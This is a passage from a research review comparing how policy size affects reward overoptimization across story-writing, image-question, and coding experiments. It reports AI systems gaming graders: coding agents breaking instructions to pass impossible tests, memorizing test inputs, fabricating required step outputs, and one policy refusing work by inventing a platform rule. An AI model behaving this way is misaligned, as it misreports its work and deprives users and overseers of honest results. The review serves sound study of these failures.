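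One difficulty is that the researchers measured time in training steps, and the 8B policy may simply have changed more per step. Settling this would take a reliable conversion between steps and KL distance, which can't be derived from the surviving KL data. The researchers smoothed some of the values before saving them and could not fully reconstruct how they had processed the others. Some of the saved values are negative, which is impossible for a KL distance.

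Each curve also comes from a single training run, and the ratings are noisy. In one comparison of 4B policies trained with reasoning judges, one policy's gold rating fell from 577 to 502 between steps 450 and 460, while another's rose from 414 to 542. Swings of that size could move the peak of a fairly flat curve to a very different step. They are a less convincing explanation for the difference between step 130 and the end of the run, but only repeated runs could show how much of that difference is chance. The intervals in the table don't include variation between training runs, because they come from resampling the stored comparisons.

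### Why the answer-only judge may only look safer

The higher ratings with answer-only judges do not show that larger policies exploit those judges less. The 4B and 8B policies peaked within 40 steps of the end of their recorded runs, which may have stopped before serious overoptimization began. Separate runs with an answer-only judge support this. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so letting the policy move further was still improving its stories by the gold evaluator's standard.

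With longer training, policies do learn to exploit such judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps, using answer-only judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Every policy eventually showed severe exploitation, though larger judges generally delayed it and allowed a higher peak. The step counts aren't comparable with those in the story experiment, because this study used GRPO with numerical scores, but the result makes it likely that the story policies would also have declined with more training.

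Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning judges could do much better than answer-only ones, the opposite of the story-writing result. Their successful judges first learned to imitate the reasoning of the gold judge, a 120B model, and then went through reinforcement learning. Without the imitation step, policies exploited the reasoning judges much as they had exploited the answer-only ones. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, so the early peaks may come from that training method rather than from reasoning itself.

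More of that training could even make a judge worse as a source of reward. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4B reasoning judge during its training. The copy from step 300 agreed with the gold evaluator on 82.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 79.2% for the copy from step 250, but training with the step-250 copy produced a better policy.

### A gold evaluator that resembles the proxies

The gold evaluator was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it shared a format with one group of judges and a model family with both. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they were trained from when stories are unlike those from Reddit. The gold evaluator and the answer-only judges might then make some of the same errors, which would hide exploitation.

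To check the ratings, the researchers had a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compare stories from 4-billion-parameter policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the story from the answer-only run in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval of 41.7 to 63.1%), which the researchers call inconclusive.

The result also looks quite different from the gold ratings. Half of the comparisons used 4B judges and half used 14B judges. The gold evaluator rated the answer-only runs 135 points higher with 4B judges and 269 points higher with 14B judges. Those leads imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, both above the top of the interval. The second evaluator used other criteria and covered only 40 prompts in each setting, so it is hardly a more accurate measure. But the difference suggests that the advantage of answer-only judges depends heavily on which evaluator is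 used. The comparison does not test whether larger policies peak earlier, because all the policies were the same size.

Another reason for doubt is that, in the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. The gold evaluator compared two stories at a time, so it could not penalize a policy for repeating an opening across stories.

Liu and colleagues found a more extreme failure of a gold judge. An 8B policy trained with one of their reasoning judges learned to refuse the user's request, invent a platform rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The 120B gold judge gave these answers high scores, and the researchers could not prevent this by changing the judge's instructions. The policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

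### The size of the policy relative to the judge

The early peaks might depend on the ratio of policy size to judge size. The next table orders runs with reasoning judges by this ratio.

| Policy | Reasoning judge | Policy size ÷ judge size | Step with the highest gold rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | 0.15 | near the end |
| 4B | 14B | 0.29 | 440 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 0.43 | near the end |
| 4B | 8B | 0.5 | 460 |
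| 4B | 4B | 1 | about 320 |
| 8B | 4B | 2 | about 130 |

Every policy smaller than its judge peaked at or near the end of training. The policy equal in size to its judge peaked earlier, and the one twice as large as its judge peaked earliest. The two runs with larger judges used a policy of the same size as the one that peaked at step 320, and it peaked more than 100 steps later in those runs.

This fits the idea that serious exploitation begins once a policy is capable enough relative to its grader. But only one run in the table has a policy larger than its judge, and that policy is also the largest overall, so its absolute size could explain the result instead. The runs with a 4B policy and a 1.7B or 0.6B judge could separate these explanations, but the paper plots them without listing their peak steps. If the ratio of policy size to judge size sets the timing, these policies should have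 peaked at least as early as the 8B policy did.

Other results in the study fit the ratio less well. With a 4B policy, the advantage of answer-only judges was 41 points with 0.6B judges, about 140 with 1.7B and 4B judges, 41 with 8B judges and 269 with 14B judges. If answer-only judges did better because larger policies overpowered the reasoning judges, this advantage should have shrunk as the judges grew.

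The best way to divide 12 billion parameters between policy and judge also depends on which of the two kinds of judge is used. The ratings below are averages over each run's five best snapshots.

| | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B policy, 4B judge | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| 4B policy, 8B judge | 1,513 | 1,488 |

With an answer-only judge, the larger policy did better even though its judge was smaller, but with a reasoning judge, using a larger judge helped more than using a larger policy.

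An earlier study of DPO seems to find the opposite, but it can't show what happens when a policy grows larger than its judge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The 1B model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the 6.9B model was less prone to it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this as a case of a larger model overoptimizing less. The models learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, with no separate judge. The only reward model was the one implied by the policy, so the two were always the same size.

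Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested relative capability more directly. Policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve school math problems, and judges marked the solutions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Wang recorded when a judge accepted half of the share of wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start. The 0.5B policy reached this point 3.5 times sooner with a judge about six times its size than the 1.5B policy did with a judge about five times its size. The opposite would be expected if a larger lead over the policy protected the judge. The 1.5B policy's judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which seems to have mattered more than its lead. However, Wang cautions that 12 combinations of policy and judge are too few to separate the two explanations.

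The steps at which the judges reached this point show no consistent effect of policy size either.

| Judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 19 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 26 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 39 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 192 | 90 |

The larger policy reached the threshold much sooner only with the strongest judge. When Wang lowered the threshold from 50% to 30%, that difference almost disappeared. The 0.5B policy reached the lower threshold at step 49 and the 1.5B policy at step 45.

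Wang's judges answered directly, and all but one were at least as large as the policy. The exception, a 0.6B judge paired with the 1.5B policy, came from a newer model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so it was smaller but not clearly weaker. The policy exploited it no sooner than it exploited the 1.5B judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that size can be a poor guide to a judge's usefulness, since training with a 1.7B judge produced a better policy on science questions than training with an 8B judge of a different design. Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of the earliest peak in the story study, where the policy trained against a reasoning judge half its size from the same model family.

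## Image questions with hand-written rewards, with policies from 2B to 32B

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. A much larger model then checked the answers and classed fewer of them as reward hacking as policy size increased. This trend runs opposite to the story experiment, in which the largest policy trained with a reasoning judge overoptimized first. But with the crudest reward, even the 32B policy's answers got worse on average. In a separate stress test, the effect of size depended on the training algorithm.

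### Two rewards for answering or refusing

The policies were Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. They had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each policy first learned to imitate 2,439 responses written by a 397B model, nearly 90% of them to harmless questions. Each policy then trained with GRPO on 649 questions.

The rewards were formulas, not learned reward models. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". The outcome-only reward then gave these points:

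| | Policy refuses | Policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky question | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless question | −1.5 | +1.5 |

It also subtracted 0.01 points per word, penalized repetition, and added 0.1 points for responses of more than five words.

The formula uses a label that marks the question as risky or harmless, but the policy sees only the image and the question. If the policy thinks a question has probability p of being risky, refusing earns more on average when

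6p > 3(1 − p), or p > 1/3.

The policy should therefore refuse many questions that are probably harmless. If a full answer is 150 words longer than a refusal, the length penalty subtracts another 1.5 points, and refusing then has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 1/6.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the choice between answering and refusing, and adds

3 · √(share of the reference response's words that the policy's response contains).

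The invented example below applies both formulas to three responses to a harmless question.

| Response | Words | Share of reference words | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100 | 36% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Vague answer | 10 | 4% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Refusal | 10 | 4% | −1.5 | −0.15 |

The outcome-only reward scores the vague answer higher than the full one, because it checks only that the policy didn't refuse. The answer-aware reward scores the full answer higher, but it still doesn't check the answer against the image, so a false description can score well if it uses the right words.

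### Results at four sizes

A 235B Qwen3-VL model judged the responses to 320 new questions, given the image, the risk label and the reference response. It classed a response as hacking if, for example, the policy refused unnecessarily or gave an answer too generic to be useful. The hacking rate is the share of responses classed as hacking. The judge also scored each policy's responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10, and these scores serve as the gold reward.

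A dash marks values that the paper only plots.

| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only: hacking rate | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Outcome-only: average change in score | −0.98 | – | – | −0.64 |
| Outcome-only: responses that got worse | – | – | – | 54.9% |
| Answer-aware: hacking rate | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer-aware: average change in score | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
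| Answer-aware: responses that got worse | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

With both rewards, the 32B policy hacked less than half as often as the 2B policy. Most of the drop came between 2B and 8B. With the outcome-only reward, going from 8B to 32B lowered the hacking rate by only 0.8 percentage points, or about three questions out of 320.

The hacking rate leaves out much of the decline in quality. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B policy's responses scored lower than before reinforcement learning, but the judge classed only 18.3% as hacking. At least 36.6% of responses got worse without being classed as hacking. The length penalty may be one reason, since it rewards shorter answers even when they leave out useful detail. The judge's criteria for hacking also don't include answering a risky question, although the judge does lower its 0-to-10 score for that.

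The hacking rate also includes failures from before reinforcement learning, so it does not measure exploitation as defined here. The average change in score is a closer measure because it compares each policy's responses with its earlier ones. With the outcome-only reward, the 32B policy's score fell about a third less than the 2B policy's. With the answer-aware reward, the change shows no trend with size, and the 2B and 32B policies improved almost equally. Yao and colleagues call this change the "reward-oracle gap", but its calculation doesn't include the proxy reward. They don't report how much proxy reward each size gained, so readers can't calculate the proxy–gold gap.

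A third reward used keyword matching to give credit for naming things visible in the image. At every policy size, the hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than with the answer-aware reward. The increase was the same at 32B as at 2B, so size gave no clear protection against this additional flaw.

### A reward for one exact refusal

For the stress test, the researchers used a reward that gives 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", whatever the question. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" get 1 point, and everything else loses 1 point. Responses longer than 15 words lose more.

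They trained 2B, 4B and 8B policies with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question (*Back to Basics*, 2024). DAPO is a modified form of GRPO.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

RLOO's hacking rate may be constant because it has reached a ceiling. A policy of any size that gives the same refusal to every question fails on all the harmless ones and is right on the risky ones, so its hacking rate is roughly the share of harmless questions. A rate of 67 to 68% would fit a test set in which about two thirds of the questions are harmless, although the researchers do not give the proportion.

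RLOO did more damage to larger policies, according to the judge's scores. Responses got worse on 79.5% of harmless questions at 2B and 86.1% at 8B, and the average drop in score also grew with size. This would happen even if every policy ended up giving the same sentence, because a policy that starts with better answers has more room to get worse.

DAPO's rate probably fell because the larger policies had learned the rewarded sentence less completely by the end of training. They can't have found good answers that also scored well, since almost nothing but a refusal scores well here. The judge is also unlikely to have missed many of the failures, because a stock refusal of a harmless question is easy to recognize.

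GRPO's lower rate may also come from weaker optimization. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, a documentation page for Swift, the training library used in the study, explains that RLOO omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight responses earns 5 points and the others earn −1, RLOO gives the successful response an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it about 2.6 because the standard deviation is about 2. Both algorithms had the same KL coefficient, so in this example the KL penalty is about twice as strong relative to the reward under GRPO. The 2B training curves fit this explanation, since RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest.

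The reason size mattered so much with DAPO is less clear. *DAPO* (2025) sets separate limits on how far training can raise or lower a token's probability in one update. Yao and colleagues suggest that these limits help larger models keep their responses varied. But their runs may not have used separate limits, because the paper lists only a DAPO loss type and a single limit of 0.2. According to Swift's *DAPO* page, that loss type averages the loss over tokens instead of over responses, and a higher upper limit needs its own setting.

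Token averaging doesn't obviously explain the results either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM* (2025) reports that GRPO's averaging favored very short answers that exploited the reward, and that DAPO's averaging reduced the problem. The rewarded sentence in the stress test was also very short, but the 2B policy had a much higher hacking rate with DAPO than with GRPO.

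Chance may also have affected the results, because the researchers report no repeated runs. A policy has to produce the exact sentence before training can reward it with 5 points, and a run that happens to do so early has more time to learn it. Yao and colleagues cite *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) as a precedent for algorithm rankings that change with size. But Li compared accuracy on school math problems, not exploitation, and found that differences in answer format contributed to the change.

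### Better answers, slower movement or a missed failure

In the main experiment, unlike in the stress test, larger policies could have earned high rewards with better answers. If they were better at telling risky questions from harmless ones, they would have been unsure less often and had less reason to refuse harmless questions under the outcome-only reward. In a related result, *VirtueBench* (2026) found that larger Qwen models were generally better at declining to answer when a video didn't contain the necessary information.

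Some of this advantage probably existed before reinforcement learning. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) paired harmless questions with harmful images and measured how often Qwen3-VL models refused. The 2B model refused 41.6% of the time, the 8B model 25.4% and the 32B model 24.8%. The outcome-only hacking rates also fell sharply up to 8B and changed little afterwards. The comparison is loose, because the questions differed and Yao and colleagues had first trained their policies on mostly harmless examples. Still, an early advantage would also explain why the 2B and 32B policies improved equally with the answer-aware reward but ended with very different hacking rates.

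Yao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by looking only at responses whose proxy reward had risen. At both 2B and 32B, hacking was more common among these responses than overall, and they conclude that training created new failures. But they didn't check whether the earlier response to the same question was also a failure. If a policy refuses a harmless question in 30 words before training and in 10 words afterwards, the length penalty alone raises the reward by 0.2, and the second refusal counts as a "newly rewarded failure". Hacking rates from before reinforcement learning would have been more informative.

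The larger policies may also have changed less during training. All four sizes had the same learning rate, KL coefficient and number of passes through the data, and in the 2022 OpenAI experiment the larger policy changed less under equal settings. The 32B policy here did change, since its average score fell by 0.64 with the outcome-only reward. But the paper gives no KL distances and includes training curves only for the 2B policy, so readers can't tell whether the larger policies changed less.

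Without KL measurements, researchers can easily overlook how little a policy has moved. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), four training runs with a low learning rate stayed at a KL distance of about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps, whereas a successful run reached 0.084. Yao and colleagues could test this explanation by comparing their policies at equal KL distances or after equal gains in proxy reward. If the gold reward then changed by the same amount for each policy, slower movement would be the likely cause of the original differences.

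The third possibility is that larger policies made mistakes the judge failed to detect. An invented detail in a fluent description is harder to spot than a needless refusal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same family, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. All the policies here came from the judge's family. If the 32B policy shared more of the judge's mistakes than the 2B policy did, its measured hacking rate would be too low.

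The judge's two measurements show no steady increase in hidden failures with policy size. The share of responses that got worse, minus the hacking rate, is the minimum share that got worse without counting as hacking. With the answer-aware reward, this minimum is 14.5% at both 2B and 32B and higher in between. But the same judge made both measurements and could have missed the same mistakes in each. Ruling this out would require human ratings or a judge from another model family.

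### Formulas and learned reward models

Because the rewards were formulas, their flaws were the same for every policy. Even the smallest policy could easily exploit them, which was also true of the medical judge's mistakes but not of the flaw in the highway task.

A learned reward model can have less obvious errors, such as overrating a particular kind of false explanation. A larger policy might be better at finding these errors or writing text that triggers them, but this experiment couldn't detect such an advantage. The coding agents in *SpecBench*, whose gaps also shrank with capability, likewise faced fixed tests rather than a learned reward model.

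## Coding agents graded by incomplete tests

Researchers can grade a policy's code by using the share of tests it passes as the proxy reward. A test suite, like the formulas in the image experiment, stays fixed during training and has no learned bias toward long or confident answers. But it checks only some inputs and behaviors, so wrong code can pass. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running the code on a fuller set of tests hidden from the policy. These tests supply the gold reward without a judge model.

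### Training against tests with loopholes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with GRPO on programming-contest problems. The training tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete test suite provided the gold reward. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the training tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Models of every size had the same tests and training budget.

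| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate after training | 8% | 48% | 65% |
| PRIME score after training | 10% | 62% | 78% |

The paper's PRIME score measures how well a policy understands the gap between the training tests and the real task. The researchers showed each policy a fixed set of programs that pass the training tests but fail the complete ones. They asked the policy whether each program solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The score is the share of programs for which judge models rated all three answers highly.

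Beigi and colleagues describe the hack rates as "threshold-like", which recalls the phase transitions in control tasks, but three model sizes are too few to establish a threshold. The hack rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling of size from 1.5B to 7B and by 17 points from 7B to 14B, so a steady rise fits these figures just as well. The researchers also list a 32B model in the series, but they discuss the effect of size only up to 14B.

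The 7B figures may come from the base model. The paper describes the series as instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), but the 7B score of 62% matches its score elsewhere for the base model. The instruction-tuned 7B model scored 74% and had a hack rate above 48%. Since the 14B model was instruction-tuned, some of its lead over the 7B model could come from that tuning rather than from size.

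A low hack rate can reflect a lack of ability rather than good behavior. A small policy that can neither solve the problems nor find the loopholes will fail the training tests, and its failures don't count as hacks.

The 14B policy overoptimized severely. Its pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as the policy stopped writing correct solutions it could write earlier.

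The scores support the argument that exploitation depends on a policy's ability to model its grader. In the 14B runs, the PRIME score passed 35% about 40 steps before the hack rate reached a sustained 25%. Among checkpoints with similar hack rates, those with higher scores had higher hack rates 20 steps later. Removing the patterns of internal activity associated with the score lowered the hack rate by 26 points and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy, although more answers then failed the training tests.

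How much a policy exploits the tests depends on more than how well it understands them. An instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had the highest PRIME score, 82%, but a lower hack rate than the other instruction-tuned models of about its size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking.

Earlier training also affected how soon the policy began exploiting the incomplete tests. When the researchers switched the 14B policy to the complete tests partway through training, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%. After they switched it back to the incomplete tests, its hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

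### Predicting a larger policy from a smaller one

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. They ran 325 training runs with Qwen3 policies of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode. In one version of the task, a loophole let the policy substitute weaker tests of its own. In the other, the policy could earn full reward by fitting only the examples shown in the problem.

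They built a simulator that tracks, for each training problem, the chances that the policy's answer is correct, a hack, or something else. After each simulated batch, it adjusts these chances according to which answers earned reward. It learned the adjustment rules from ten runs of the 0.6B policy. It then predicted runs of the 4B policy from those rules, the 4B policy's answers from before training, and the planned training settings.

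Across eight training plans for the 4B policy, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The predictions used rules learned from a policy about a seventh of its size, which should have worked badly if the larger policy had searched for exploits in a very different way. The result suggests that size affected onset largely through the answers each policy gave before training, which is consistent with the Bayesian argument. But it covers only two sizes from one model family, and Deng and colleagues draw no general conclusion about which size hacks sooner.

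The starting hack rate did not reliably predict onset on its own, and some policies that hacked more before training took much longer to reach it. Correct answers also earn reward, so training favors hacks less when a policy often solves the problems. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be why hacking took over sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones, since correct answers were rare by the time the policy reached the hard problems.

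Sampling more answers per problem also led to earlier onset, which fits the argument that training can directly reinforce only the hacks it samples. The 4B policy apparently never reached onset in the plan with less than half the usual learning rate. Both the simulator and a set of real runs predicted that plan with zero error, as expected if every run had reached the final step without hacking taking over.

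Onset also varied a lot between runs with identical settings. Using the median onset of five real runs to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. Single runs must vary even more, which adds to the doubts about the early peaks in the story-writing study.

### Selecting from weaker and stronger models

Incomplete tests can also let wrong solutions through when no training is involved. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as "Inference Scaling fLaws"), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a method in which a model keeps writing solutions until one passes. They took passing solutions to short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP and ran them on extended versions of the tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing solutions that were wrong.

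This would happen even if weaker models were no better at fooling the tests. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and each wrong solution has probability f of passing anyway. The share of passing solutions that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If f is 10%, this share is about 19% for a model that is right 30% of the time and only 2% for one that is right 80% of the time, because the weaker model submits more wrong solutions. Even with unlimited attempts, the weaker model's first solution to pass the tests would be right only 81% of the time, so a model that is right 85% of the time would beat it with a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that several real models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, however often they tried.

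More attempts can even do harm. The researchers gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong solution that passed the tests a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because a problem that takes many attempts is usually hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was large enough, the best number of attempts for the weakest models was zero.

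That study used short problems and models that are now old, but *SpecBench* found a similar pattern in 2026 with agents that build whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check whether those features work together, as the task description requires. The agents could run the visible tests and revise their code repeatedly.

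Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores depended almost entirely on the hidden scores. Stronger models scored higher on the hidden tests and therefore had smaller gaps. Strength here means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so the result concerns capability, not parameter count.

The paper calls the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as a compiler, which is clearly exploitation, but an agent that honestly tries to build a database and can't get two features to work together also produces a gap. The gaps grew with program size, from a worst case of 21 percentage points in tasks of under 10,000 lines to 100 in tasks of over 25,000 lines.

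More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout and grew in later rounds in several settings. The coding agent Codex had its largest gap with the method that kept whichever version had the best visible score, but another agent, OpenCode, did better with that method than with one that explored several branches.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

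In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found a different relationship with capability. They took problems from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. One version altered a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheated.

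On 349 problems from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when a single expected test result was wrong. When tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. The researchers conclude that stronger models generally cheat more.

The trend has exceptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was also much rarer on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, where GPT-5's rate with a single wrong result was 2.9%.

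Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under looser instructions. Strict instructions cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On SWE-bench, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12% when the models were given a way to report a faulty task and stop. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

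The cheating rate counts only successful attempts, so a weak model that tries to get around the tests and fails is scored as if it had not cheated. Some of the rise with capability may therefore reflect skill at cheating more than willingness. Consistent with this, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier problems. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require the model to understand the software first.

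### How both results can hold

The two benchmarks are compatible if a model tries an honest solution first. Let h be the chance that it succeeds, and let c be the chance that it passes with wrong code when it doesn't. The chance that it passes with wrong code is then

(1 − h) · c.

Greater capability can raise both h and c. The invented figures below show the result on ordinary tasks and on impossible tasks, where h is zero.

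| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves an ordinary task honestly, h | 30% | 80% |
| Passes with wrong code when it has no honest solution, c | 40% | 80% |
| Passes an ordinary task with wrong code | 28% | 16% |
| Passes an impossible task | 40% | 80% |

The stronger model is twice as likely to get wrong code past the tests when it has no honest solution, but it finds honest solutions more often on ordinary tasks. In *SpecBench*, almost all models passed the visible tests, so c was close to 1 for all of them and the gap depended mainly on h. ImpossibleBench removes h and measures only c.

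If this explanation is right, making the honest solution harder without changing the loopholes should increase exploitation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this on 13 models that used tools to process data, analyze logs, speed up programs and reconstruct missing records. Each task had a standard and a hard version with the same opportunities for shortcuts. A successful honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. All 13 models took more forbidden shortcuts in the hard version.

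The explanation works less well for policies in training. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the 14B policy could solve almost half the problems honestly by step 100, but hacking still took over. A loophole that works on every problem earns reward more reliably than honest code that works on half of them, so continued training can favor the loophole even on problems the policy could solve honestly. Capability may therefore make a finished model less likely to exploit a test suite, but may not do the same for a policy that is still training against it.

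### The same size with different post-training

Comparisons between finished models mix the effect of size with the effects of everything else their developers did differently. One pair in Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, separates these effects better because both models share a 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same initial training on text. V3's post-training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

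The table shows this pair and four other models. A run counts towards the exploit rate if its logs show at least one forbidden shortcut, such as making up the output of a required step.

| | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
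| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

R1-Zero exploited the standard tasks about 23 times as often as V3, although the two are the same size and solved similar shares of the tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for the exploitation rates are 10.0 to 18.5% for R1-Zero and 0.1 to 2.6% for V3. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 also solved nearly equal shares, but only o3 took shortcuts on standard tasks. Neither size nor task success explains these differences.

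Thaman cautions that the DeepSeek comparison is observational. The two models' post-training differs in more than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference in their exploitation rates. R1-Zero also lacked the further training that developers usually use to make a model helpful and safe. Claude Opus 4.5's exploitation rate of zero suggests that such training can keep exploitation low in a very capable model, at least on standard tasks.

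The exact rates may also be unreliable. Thaman describes ten instances of each kind of task, each with six graded steps. A single exploit in those 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, but Thaman reports V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8% for each kind of task. This discrepancy is probably too small to explain the contrast with R1-Zero.

Cheating has also interfered with measurements of the most capable models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on software tasks that take people from minutes to many hours. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR also estimated how long a task could take a person before the model's success rate fell to half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if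 cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR considers neither figure reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The lower figure may be too low because it counts a task as failed when the model cheated, even if the model could have solved it honestly. The higher figure gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

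The evaluation doesn't show that greater capability caused the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's result under the stricter count, 11.3 hours, is roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. By that count, the model with the highest detected rate of cheating was not the most capable one. GPT-5.6 Sol also differs from the Claude models in its training and developer, and METR did not train any of them against the tests it used.

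## How the designs differ and what the differences explain

Researchers who trained policies of several sizes measured such different things that their numbers can't be combined. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, avoids comparing figures across papers for the same reason. The last column of the table therefore gives only the direction of each result. A dash means it is unclear whether the researchers repeated any runs.

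| Study | Policy sizes | Proxy reward | Gold measure | Horizontal axis | Repeated runs | Result for larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B, 6B | Learned reward model | 6B reward model | KL distance | Apparently none | Smaller gain, similar peak and gap |
| Pan and colleagues | 100- to 10,000-fold range | Formula | Formula | Network size | – | Worse in five of nine cases |
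| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | Learned reward model | Benchmark accuracy | None (total gain) | – | Smaller gain |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B to 32B | Judge with rubrics | Three stronger judges | Training steps | None | Similar rise in exploitation rate |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.7B to 8B | Judge with rubrics | Stronger judge | Training steps | One setting | No steady trend |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 4B judge | 32B judge | Training steps | None | Earlier peak, with reasoning judges only |
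| Wang, on judge hacking | 0.5B, 1.5B | Judge | Correct answers | Training steps | – | No consistent effect |
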